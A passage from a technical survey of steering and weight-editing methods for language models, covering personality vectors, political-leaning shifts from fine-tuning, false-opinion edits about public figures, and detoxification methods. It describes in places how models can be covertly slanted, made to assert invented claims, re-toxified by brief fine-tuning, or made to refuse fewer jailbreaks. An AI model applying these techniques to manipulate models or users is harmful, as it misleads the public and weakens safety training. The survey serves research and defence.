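If each trait has its own vector, an operator can in principle combine them, using

$$h' = h + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

to make a model more outgoing and less nervous at the same time. *PERSONA* tested this idea with its ten Big Five vectors, first trying them one at a time at different strengths. Five of them show the range of the judge's scores, which run from 0 to 100.

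| Vector | Strength −1 | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | – | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The unsteered model was already so dependable that it had almost no room to improve. The self-interested vector had little effect, which *PERSONA* attributes to safety training. But carelessness also goes against what developers train for, and it rose from 2.8 to 83.8. Alternatively, the model may have tended to avoid writing selfish answers when the researchers built the vector, leaving them with poor contrast data.

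The results for nervousness also complicate Sheta's finding that neuroticism resists steering in both directions. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) found that neuroticism was also the hardest trait to produce by prompting, and suggests that safety training discourages anxious and angry language, which could explain why the trait is hard to raise. It is hard to lower because many models already score close to the minimum. Yet Bhandari and colleagues raised it from 1.6 to 4.0 in Llama 3 8B, but only from 1.0 to 2.0 in Ministral 8B. The resistance seems to depend on the model and the method as much as on the trait.

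*PERSONA* then combined vectors and had the model respond to scenarios based on the BFI-44 questionnaire. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. Subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" alone did. This last result is less impressive because the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so subtracting "solitary" is much like doubling the strength of "outgoing".

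Traits are easy to combine only if their vectors are close to perpendicular, which is how *PERSONA* describes its own. Bhandari and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. Adding an extraversion vector of length 1 therefore also moves the activation 0.68 along openness. Gaining the same amount of extraversion without moving along openness requires a vector about 36% longer, since $1/\sqrt{1-0.68^2} \approx 1.36$. When Bhandari and colleagues made all five vectors perpendicular, the steering became much weaker, so they corrected only the pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

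*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* also reports that trait vectors interfere with each other when several are simply added together. Its method trains the vectors in sequence, computing each one on activations that the earlier ones have already shifted. This improves control over several traits at once, but each vector depends on the ones trained before it, so adding a new trait takes more than computing one vector in the usual way.

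*PERSONA* also compared single vectors with other methods on PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions for each trait. On Llama 3 8B, the vectors scored 9.60 out of 10, fine-tuning scored 9.61, and a prompt with a detailed trait description scored 9.43, so good methods are hard to tell apart on this benchmark. A prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39, and it trailed the vectors mostly on openness and neuroticism.

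### When the prompt asks for a different personality

A harder test is to request one personality in the prompt and steer towards another. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, did this with extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They trained a probe at every layer to recognise which of the three the prompt had requested. While the model wrote its answer, they checked each layer's activation for each new token. If the probe did not already report the target trait, they made the smallest change that would bring the probe's estimate for that trait to a chosen probability $p$. For a probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$, that change is

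$$\Delta = \frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p} - b - w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\; w.$$

This edit grows with the activation's distance from the target, unlike a fixed steering vector. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was prompted for an extraverted opinion of Murano, the Venetian island of glassmakers, but steered towards neuroticism. It called the island "the epitome of Venetian anxiety" and interrupted itself with sighs and shudders.

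Ju and colleagues' edit succeeded in 44% of cases on the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B across all six combinations of requested and target traits, according to a classifier. A method that puts examples in the prompt succeeded in 33% of cases and one that edits the weights in 30%, but neither ever turned an agreeable or extraverted answer into a neurotic one. Ju and colleagues' edit turned agreeable answers into neurotic ones in 49% of cases and extraverted answers into neurotic ones in 26%. The reverse change from neurotic to agreeable worked in only 3% of cases.

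That failure shows that a trait can be readable without being changeable, because the probes could tell the three traits apart almost perfectly in the upper layers. Ju and colleagues point out that neuroticism and agreeableness are far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them, but that distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot be the whole explanation. How the probes were trained may also matter. They were trained on the last token of the prompt, just after an instruction to show a certain personality, so they could succeed by detecting the instruction. The edits were made at later tokens, while the model was writing the answer.

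Still, a partial success is notable, because explicit descriptions consistently overrode steering vectors in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. Correcting every layer at every token probably makes the steering harder to override with a prompt. It also increases the average time per answer from 0.19 to 0.56 minutes.

### Steering summaries towards toxicity

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, applied the same difference-of-means method to the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of text. They wrote 100 contrasting pairs of texts for each property and steered 13 models as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Topic, sentiment and readability shifted as intended. In the smallest Llama model, steering at strength 1 raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.20, and strength 2 raised it to 0.79. A prompt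 asking for optimism gave an average of 0.27.

Steering hardly changed toxicity. In the same model, the average toxicity score was 0.00 both without steering and at a strength of 1, and 0.10 at a strength of 2, where the text had already deteriorated. At higher strengths, the models often repeated toxic words instead of writing toxic summaries. Braun and colleagues conclude that the vector captures toxicity but that safety training stops the model from expressing it until steering is strong enough to push the activations outside their normal range.

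The task may be another reason, because a summary of a news article can easily be gloomier or simpler but offers little occasion to insult anyone. When Braun and colleagues also added a prompt that encouraged toxicity, Llama 3B wrote toxic summaries at moderate strengths without breaking down completely. The prompt could have weakened the effect of safety training or given the model a reason to be abusive, so this result fits both explanations. Steering untuned models on the same task would help to distinguish them. *Steering at the Source* strongly increased malicious behaviour in two chat models by steering a single attention layer, so safety training is not an absolute barrier.

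The experiment also could not show whether the method reduces toxicity, which is what most developers would want from it. Subtracting the vector had no measurable effect, but the summaries contained almost no toxicity to remove. A fair test would need prompts that regularly provoke abusive output, such as those in RealToxicityPrompts or TET.

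## Changing political leaning in the weights

Unlike a steering vector, a change to the weights stays in the model, so everyone who runs that copy gets the new leaning. The usual way to make such a change is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For politics, these are typically questions $x$ with answers $y$ from one side. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

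$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is low when the model gives those answers a high probability.

The algorithm is the same for any axis, and a political shift takes little data. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) introduced IDEOINST, a set of about 6,000 questions on six topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A thousand question-and-answer pairs were enough to shift both Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5, the more capable model, shifted more easily. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three open models towards positions ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning had a large effect, and explicit prompts added only minor refinements. In the 8values audit, personas had a much stronger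 effect on the newer commercial models, perhaps because those models follow instructions better.

### Why training on one issue moves others

Keeping the change to one topic is harder. If all the training questions are about tax, $L$ does not depend on what the model writes about immigration, so training on $L$ does not prevent those answers from changing too.

As a simplified example, suppose that a model's leaning on each issue is the sum of a general part $g$, shared by all issues, and a part $s$ specific to that issue. All of these parts start at 0, and the model is trained on tax answers with a leaning of 1. Changing $g$ and changing $s_{\text{tax}}$ have the same effect on the tax answers, so gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both at the same rate and stops when each is 0.5. The model's leaning on immigration is now 0.5, although none of the training examples were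 about immigration.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found this kind of spread with very mild data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions answered in dry academic prose, all of which passed OpenAI's moderation checks. An LLM judge then rated the political leaning of the model's answers in ten other areas, including criminal justice and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on free-market economics moved these answers 0.186 to the right on average, and training on left-leaning economics moved them 0.168 to the left.

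Data for ordinary business uses had similar effects. Workplace advice that explained individual problems in structural terms moved the model 0.152 to the left. Left- or right-slanted answers to 62 practical questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, had about three-quarters of the effect of the academic answers. Even the "balanced" economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so developers can't assume that balanced-looking data will leave a model's politics unchanged.

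Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. They found that putting five training examples in the prompt often moved the original model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but much less outside economics. Prompting can therefore give a quick preview of what fine-tuning might do. The result is weaker evidence that fine-tuning generalises differently from prompting, because the prompt contained only five examples, while fine-tuning used 200 examples repeated four times.

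Two other results suggest that an inferred identity is not the whole explanation. The model trained on right-wing economics gave more extreme answers both to prompts that invited hard-right views (from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1) and to prompts that invited hard-left ones (from 0.11 to 0.31). Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the safety training against extreme answers of any kind. The right-trained models also chose "starboard" over "port" more often than before, which looks like simple word association. Graham and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

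The size of the effect depends on the model. In Gemma 3 12B, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Some fine-tuning changes political answers without moving them clearly left or right. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B to support either coastal or southern teams. For each political question, the original model nearly always gave the same rating, while the fine-tuned versions spread their answers over several.

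Graham and colleagues found that mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the political shift but did not eliminate it. The left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained one still had a significant shift in two of the ten areas.

### Political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the shared part of a model's leaning in its MLP blocks. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a block's expanded vector. For each of IDEOINST's topics (crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), they fine-tuned one copy of the model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They ran both copies on the same texts and scored each neuron $i$ by how much its activation $a_i$ differed between them:

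$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(j) - a_i^{\text{left}}(j)\right)^2},$$

where $j$ runs over the $T$ tokens of the responses. A neuron that is more active in the right-trained copy can get the same score as one that is less active.

Zhang and colleagues took the highest-scoring 5% of neurons for each topic. They call a neuron general if it is on the list for all six topics, and topic-specific if it is on a topic's list but is not general. About 4.35% of all neurons were general and 0.65% topic-specific, mostly in the top layers. Their conclusion that political neurons make up roughly 5% of a model follows from the 5% cutoff they chose. The overlap between topics is more informative, since about 87% of the neurons on each topic's list were on all the others.

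Some of this overlap may have little to do with politics. The score uses raw activations, so neurons that always have large activations will tend to rank highly after any fine-tuning. Style may also contribute. In one IDEOINST example about criminal justice, the left-leaning answer flatly says that Black people receive less fair treatment, while the right-leaning one hedges and recommends judging each case separately. If many pairs differ like this, neurons that respond to hedging will count as political. The label "topic-specific" is also loose, since it covers neurons that were listed for as many as five topics.

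To test whether these neurons affect the model's answers, Zhang and colleagues copied their activations from a model trained to lean right into the original model as it generated text. Copying the general neurons shifted Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the right across topics. Copying the neurons specific to one topic shifted answers on that topic substantially and answers on other topics only a little. Three other Llama and Qwen models behaved similarly. These results show that the neurons influence the answers. However, the general group is nearly seven times as large, which could explain part of its broader effect.

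#### Freezing the general neurons

Their remedy, InhibitFT, freezes only the general neurons' output weights during fine-tuning. In the simplified example, this would fix $g$ at 0, so the whole shift would have to come from $s_{\text{tax}}$. To measure spread, Zhang and colleagues scored each topic from −1 (every answer left-leaning) to 1 (every answer right-leaning) and took the root-mean-square change over the five topics that were not in the training data. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after right-leaning training.

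| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The trained topic still shifted as intended. Zhang and colleagues report that InhibitFT reduced the spread by about 20% on average. For three of the four models, this figure matches the absolute fall in the score, about 0.20. Relative to the original spread, the average reduction was 33% to 40%, depending on the model. This is a larger effect than the reported 20%, but most of the spread remains.

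Freezing random neurons did not help, so the selection matters. Freezing far more neurons, with a 25% threshold, made the spread from crime rise again to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues think a looser threshold separates the two groups less precisely. Another possible reason is that training can still shift the model's general leaning through weights that remain free, including those of the attention heads.

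Finding the general neurons required twelve fine-tuned copies of each model. Anyone applying the method to another model or axis would have to repeat this fine-tuning with data for several topics. The checks for side effects covered grammar and relevance but not knowledge or reasoning.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Training on ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, can also change a model's political behaviour. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia and another on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok. They used the same 52,304 political topics and the same training settings for both. For each copy, they trained a small add-on to the weights in a single pass through the articles.

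They then tested the models in simulated debates. Each model first gave its view on a proposition from the Political Compass Test. Another model, playing a user, argued for or against the proposition over five turns, using reasons typical of the left or the right. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. LLM judges labelled each reply as challenging, qualifying, accepting or amplifying the user's argument. Accepting and amplifying counted as adoption.

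The left-right gap is the probability that the model's final reply adopts a left-wing user's argument, minus the same probability for a right-wing user. A regression adjusts for the position the user defends, how far that position is from the model's first answer, and the user's apparent expertise and style of argument. A gap of +13.1 percentage points therefore means that the model adopted left-wing arguments more often than right-wing arguments for the same position.

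| Version of the model | Gap for Qwen3-8B | Gap for Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Adapted on Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Adapted on Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

The estimate of −1.2 has a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 1.0, so training on Grokipedia removed the gap but did not clearly reverse it. The 14.4-point difference between the two adapted versions is well established, with an interval from 11.9 to 16.9. These intervals reflect variation between propositions rather than between training runs, although the similar result in the larger model makes a chance result less likely.

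A model with a left-right gap of zero is not necessarily politically neutral, because the gap is designed to exclude any preference for progressive or conservative positions. In the main experiment, final replies from four unadapted models adopted the user's argument 68% of the time when the user defended a progressive position and 27% when the position was conservative. The Grokipedia version could still favour progressive positions while treating left-wing and right-wing reasons for them alike. The gap also does not show whether the model became more receptive to the right or less receptive to the left.

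The Wikipedia version is a useful control because it shows how much the gap changes just from training on encyclopedia articles. The control is imperfect because Grokipedia's machine-written articles may differ from Wikipedia's in style as well as politics.

### The Neutral Mask

Instruction-tuned models tend to sound more neutral than their base models, which have only learned to continue text. Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that alignment training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, hides partisanship without removing it. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model described the Foundation from the outside and listed its positions.

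Tam measured the activations at layer 18 along the partisan direction from the earlier study of congressional tweets. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the Instruct model's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam interprets the narrower range as a sign that alignment training compressed the partisan signal. However, the direction came from a probe trained on the Instruct model, and Tam acknowledges that it may not measure partisanship in the base model.

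It may not measure the slant of the Instruct model's answers well either. That model's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, even though its text was balanced. Tam traces most of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet, and some of it to a feature for formal, numbered text. The prompt format could also explain some of the compression. The Instruct model's replies often restart the sentence, as if answering a chat message. If Tam used the chat format, every prompt ended with the same formatting tokens, which would make the final activations more similar regardless of topic.

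The second piece of evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder. Five features that respond to partisan tweets, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were occasionally active in the base model but inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. But Tam's earlier study found these features by running tweets through the Instruct model, so they can be active in that model. They may have been inactive on the prompts because most of those unfinished sentences were not partisan. The features are also harder to interpret in the base model, where one was active on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

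Tam then added individual features to the activations. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that alignment training has cut the causal path from partisan representations to text. As further support, Tam notes that the partisan scores moved by the same amount in both models. This is true by arithmetic. Adding $\alpha\hat d$ to any activation $h$ changes its score along a direction $w$ by

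$$(h + \alpha \hat d)\cdot w - h\cdot w = \alpha\,\hat d\cdot w,$$

which does not depend on $h$ or on the model.

The difference in the text is evidence that the Instruct model is harder to steer with these features, but not that its partisan direction no longer affects the text. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while the same strength along the full partisan direction moved it by 12. Tam's earlier study had produced partisan text from the Instruct model by steering along that full direction. Together, these results suggest that alignment training left a usable partisan direction in this model but made partisan text harder to trigger.

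Studies of other models support parts of this account. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the training data of three model families, and that this skew correlated strongly with the views of most of the base models. Much of the leaning therefore seems to arise before alignment. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), instruction tuning increased the share of neutral responses from 3% to 22% in Gemma, 0% to 11% in Llama and 5% to 16% in Qwen. Tuning could have this effect by masking a model's leaning or by removing it.

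Alignment can also change a model's positions rather than hide them. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that instruction tuning reversed the direction of a model's bias on some questions, with an especially strong effect on a question about state security.

### Editing what a model says a politician believes

Other weight edits change what a model claims about public figures' politics. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FOE (Factual Opinion Editing with Evidence) to test this. It contains 2,178 documented opinions held by 261 US public figures. Each edit is meant to make the model claim that a figure holds the opposite opinion, for example that Donald Trump supports higher taxes on the wealthy.

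Cao and colleagues tested eight methods for getting Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to state a false opinion. An LLM judge scored each answer 0 if it did not state the opinion, 1 if it stated the opinion without consistent evidence, and 2 if it also cited supporting evidence, which could be invented. Steering vectors built from a single pair of statements scored at most 0.54. Most of the fine-tuning methods scored about 1, as did ROME, which rewrites weights in one MLP layer so that a person's name retrieves a new claim. After one ROME edit, Mistral claimed that Kamala Harris supported an absolute right to gun ownership, but cited her work on an assault weapons ban as evidence.

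Cao and colleagues found a simple way to make the false claims more convincing. They edited a claim into the model, asked the model for evidence, and then edited the claim in again with the invented evidence attached. On Llama, this raised the score from 0.99 to 1.64 for ROME and from 1.00 to 1.90 for a method that fine-tunes one layer. The edits hardly affected general reasoning, but when a user challenged the claim twice, both methods' scores on Llama fell to 0.

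The edits also affected other facts. After an ordinary ROME edit of one opinion, Llama's score for correctly reporting the same person's other opinions fell from 1.73 to 0.08. For other people's opinions on the same issue, it fell from 1.74 to 0.75. Attaching evidence reduced the damage, but the score for the same person's other opinions was still only 0.29.

None of these scores measures the model's own leaning. A left-leaning model can accurately report that Trump opposes higher taxes on the wealthy, and an edit can make it report the opposite without changing its own position on those taxes. Researchers can distinguish an opinion edit from a change of leaning by asking the model both what Trump thinks about such taxes and whether the government should raise them. A successful opinion edit changes only the first answer, while a clean change of leaning changes only the second.

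## Changing toxicity and personality in the weights

Detoxification mostly removes behaviour, so a simpler edit than retraining can work. A researcher can look for the directions in a model's activations that distinguish toxic from civil text, then change the weights so that the model no longer produces activations along those directions. Personality is harder to edit because both ends of a trait are useful, and because some applications require changing it on only one topic.

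### Projecting out toxic directions

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced an edit of this kind called ProFS (projection filter for subspaces). It needs pairs of texts, one toxic and one civil, but no training. For pair $i$, let $x_i^+$ be the activation for the toxic text at some layer and $x_i^-$ the activation for the civil one. Uppaal and colleagues assume that

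$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + c_i + u_i^+, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + c_i + u_i^-.$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction that nearly all text shares, the columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, $c_i$ is the context common to both texts, and the $u$ terms are noise. ProFS then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the civil activation from the toxic one. The context cancels, leaving the toxic part, some noise and a remainder along $\mu$.
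2. Remove that remainder by deleting each difference's component along the average civil activation.
3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $T$ and apply singular value decomposition, $T = U\Sigma V^\top$. This finds the direction along which the differences are largest overall, then the largest one perpendicular to it, and so on. Keep the first $k$ directions as the columns of $V$.
4. Multiply the output matrix $W$ of each chosen MLP block by a projection:

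$$P = I - VV^\top, \qquad W' = PW.$$

Suppose there is one toxic direction, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and one column of $W$ is $(1, 2)$. The column's component along $v$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$. Subtracting $2.2v = (1.32, 1.76)$ leaves $(-0.32, 0.24)$, which is perpendicular to $v$. Repeating this for every other column stops the block from adding to the residual stream along $v$. The edit applies the ablation formula for activations to the weights, which makes it permanent. It removes less than ablating the residual stream does, because attention heads and unedited layers can still write along $v$.

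The second step is needed to keep the model's writing coherent. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped it in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the average toxicity score fell to 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the full method. But perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, because the edit also removed a direction for common words such as "the" and "and". The choice of layers matters too. Editing the top ten of the 24 layers reduced toxicity from 48% to 27%, while editing the bottom ten raised it to 75%.

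To interpret the directions, Uppaal and colleagues listed the tokens most strongly associated with each one. At layer 14 of GPT-2, the first two directions were associated with swear words, the third with words like "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth with words like "nation" and "globalization". They therefore removed only the first two from GPT-2. The topical directions probably appear because the paired texts do not really share a context. The civil texts start from Wikipedia passages, and a program wrote toxic continuations that often change the subject. In one pair, both texts begin with the same film title, but the civil one describes a series of interviews and the toxic one describes a dumpster fire.

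For four larger models, with 6 or 7 billion parameters, the researchers removed ten directions, some of which could easily represent topics. Any damage was too small to show up in the average score on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, which changed by less than one percentage point in each model.

#### What happens when the labels are wrong

ProFS is unusually insensitive to swapped labels. If somebody marks the civil text in a pair as toxic, the difference $t_i$ becomes $-t_i$. The directions in $V$ depend only on

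$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top,$$

and the two minus signs cancel. With half of the labels swapped, GPT-2's toxicity after editing was 28.2%, hardly worse than the 26.8% with correct labels. An ordinary steering vector would fail here, because averaging as many reversed differences as correct ones gives roughly zero.

This protection covers only swaps within a pair. Some pairs in the dataset contain no toxic text, and these still contribute irrelevant differences. The same cancellation also removes any information about which pole is toxic. Swapping all the labels therefore can't make a model more toxic with ProFS, because it would produce nearly the same edit.

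### The link with preference training

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of one step of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a prompt $x$ with a civil answer $y_c$ and a toxic answer $y_t$, DPO reduces

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x)}\right),$$

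where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the civil answer becomes more likely relative to the toxic one.

The argument uses a simplified model with one weight matrix $W$, in which a token $y$ with output vector $w_y$ gets the score $w_y^\top W x$. At the start of training, the gradient is proportional to

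$$-\sum_i \left(w_{y_c,i}\,x_{c,i}^\top - w_{y_t,i}\,x_{t,i}^\top\right),$$

where $x_{c,i}$ and $x_{t,i}$ are the activations for the two texts. By the assumption about activations, these contain the toxic directions along with $\mu$, context and noise. DPO relies on a large number of pairs to average out the noise, while singular value decomposition picks out the strongest directions immediately. As a check, Uppaal and colleagues computed real DPO gradients in GPT-2. The ProFS directions accounted for much more of these gradients than of a random matrix, especially in later layers and with more examples.

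ProFS and DPO are related, but calling ProFS "one step of DPO" overstates the similarity. In the simplified model, the toxic directions are on the input side of $W$, whereas ProFS removes them from the output side. DPO also depends on which answer is labeled toxic. With half of the labels swapped, it left GPT-2 slightly more toxic than before, at 51.4%.

The practical advantage of ProFS is that it needs far less data. The table gives GPT-2's toxicity after each method, starting from 48.0%.

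| Pairs of texts | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 26.6% |

With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. ProFS made the text slightly less fluent, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO left perplexity almost unchanged. DExperts, which uses other models during generation, reduced toxicity much further, to 13.9%, but its text was less fluent and each answer took more computation.

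Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS to general preferences about good answers. They edited Mistral 7B using 500 preference pairs, and GPT-4o mini rated the edited model above the original in 78% of comparisons, against 74% for DPO. One example suggests that the judging was lenient. Asked how to steal coworkers' bank logins, the edited model produced a chain of near-repetitions that included "You can't, but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed". GPT-4o mini rated this above the original model's answer, which explained that encryption would prevent the theft.

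### Is the toxicity really gone?

Two papers from 2026 argue that earlier methods leave too much toxicity in the model. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied the vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. Switching off the 500 vectors most aligned with toxicity lowered the toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. One reason is that neurons can have negative activations. A vector that favours harmless words when its neuron's activation is positive can favour swear words when the activation is negative, so the model can produce toxic output using vectors that seem harmless.

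This supports removing whole directions, as ProFS does. But Duan and colleagues also found that the strongest difference at many layers was unrelated to toxicity. In Qwen3, it corresponded to swear words at layers 21 and 22 but to words like "conference" and "broadcasting" at layer 27. Their method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from all layers, keeps those whose corresponding tokens appear most often on a list of bad words, and combines them into one set for the whole model. It produced less toxicity than ProFS on six models. Both methods also beat DPO and supervised safety training, with less data.

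An earlier paper on the method, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), found that the toxic directions generally take up less than 1% of the activations' dimensions. Projecting them out at every layer could still damage the model significantly, so researchers still need to choose which layers to edit.

The word list makes GLOSS more specific to toxicity than ProFS. A researcher could replace the list with a classifier's scores, but introversion and conservatism would each need a separate classifier. The word list also favours directions for profanity, and polite-sounding abuse may use other directions.

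Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that DPO and similar methods only make toxic answers less likely, and that an attacker can bring them back by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten examples. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell from each token's activation whether the text is toxic. At the same time, it trains the language model to make the classifier fail, while keeping the model's predictions on civil text close to those of the original model.

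On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced average toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. It also resisted renewed fine-tuning and adversarial prompts better than competing methods. Sepahvand and colleagues tested only models with at most about 2 billion parameters and did not include ProFS. ProFS may well fail the fine-tuning test, because a projection does not stop later training from restoring the deleted directions.

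### Model Surgery

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, change the weights by adding a direction instead of deleting one. They first train a linear probe on the Jigsaw comments to recognise toxicity from a model's activations. It was about 90% accurate in Llama 2 7B. They then edit the gate matrix of the MLP blocks. Each row of this matrix determines how strongly one neuron responds to the incoming activation. Wang and colleagues choose the rows that point most nearly opposite to the toxic probe direction $w$ and change each row $r$ to

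$$r' = r + \alpha w.$$

For an activation $x$, the neuron's input rises by $\alpha\, w\cdot x$, so the edit has a large effect when $x$ looks toxic and almost none when $x$ is nearly perpendicular to $w$. As an invented example, let $w = (1, 0)$, $r = (-1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, so that $r' = (0.5, 0)$. For a toxic activation of $(2, 0)$, the edit raises the neuron's input from −2 to 1, which switches the neuron on. For a maths problem with activation $(0, 3)$, the input stays at 0. Wang and colleagues expect neurons that are normally inactive during toxic text to push the output away from toxicity once they are switched on.

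Editing 16,384 of the 352,256 gate rows in Llama 2 7B took half an hour on one GPU. The table compares the results with three alternatives. Lower scores are better on the two toxicity tests. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written texts for testing implicit hate speech. The last column averages four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General ability |
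|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 |
| Subtracting the probe from activations | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Model Surgery | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 |

The comparison with activation steering fits the proposed mechanism. Subtracting the probe changes the activations for every text, including maths problems, while Model Surgery mostly affects texts that resemble toxic ones. The fine-tuning result is less informative, because Wang and colleagues found toxic comments labelled as civil in the training data. DPO also did far better here than in Uppaal and colleagues' test on GPT-2, so its weak result on GPT-2 may not apply to other models.

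The improvement on implicit hate was smaller, especially in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the ToxiGen score fell only from 84.2 to 67.7. A probe trained on insulting comments may miss much of the hostility that people express politely. The choice of rows also mattered more for implicit hate. Adding the probe to random rows reduced the RealToxicityPrompts score to 15.0 but left ToxiGen at 74.5.

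This edit, unlike a projection, can be applied with either a positive or a negative sign, to push a model's behavior in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama 2, which refused 65% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) before editing, 77% after an edit with one sign, and 50% after an edit with the other. They also made Llama 2 7B more positive or more negative in tone. Starting from the detoxified model, they trained a second probe and used it to make the model more negative, which raised the share of negative responses from 65% to 74% and left toxicity about the same.

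The strength is harder to control. In one example, a feminist calls a man named Benjamin a "sexist pig" and a "misogynist", and the text did not change for any $\alpha$ from −3 to 0.5. At 0.9 he became a "sick" and "dangerous" man, and at 1.0 a "suffering male artist". The last version is less abusive, but it no longer makes sense as an accusation.

### A broader comparison of training-free methods

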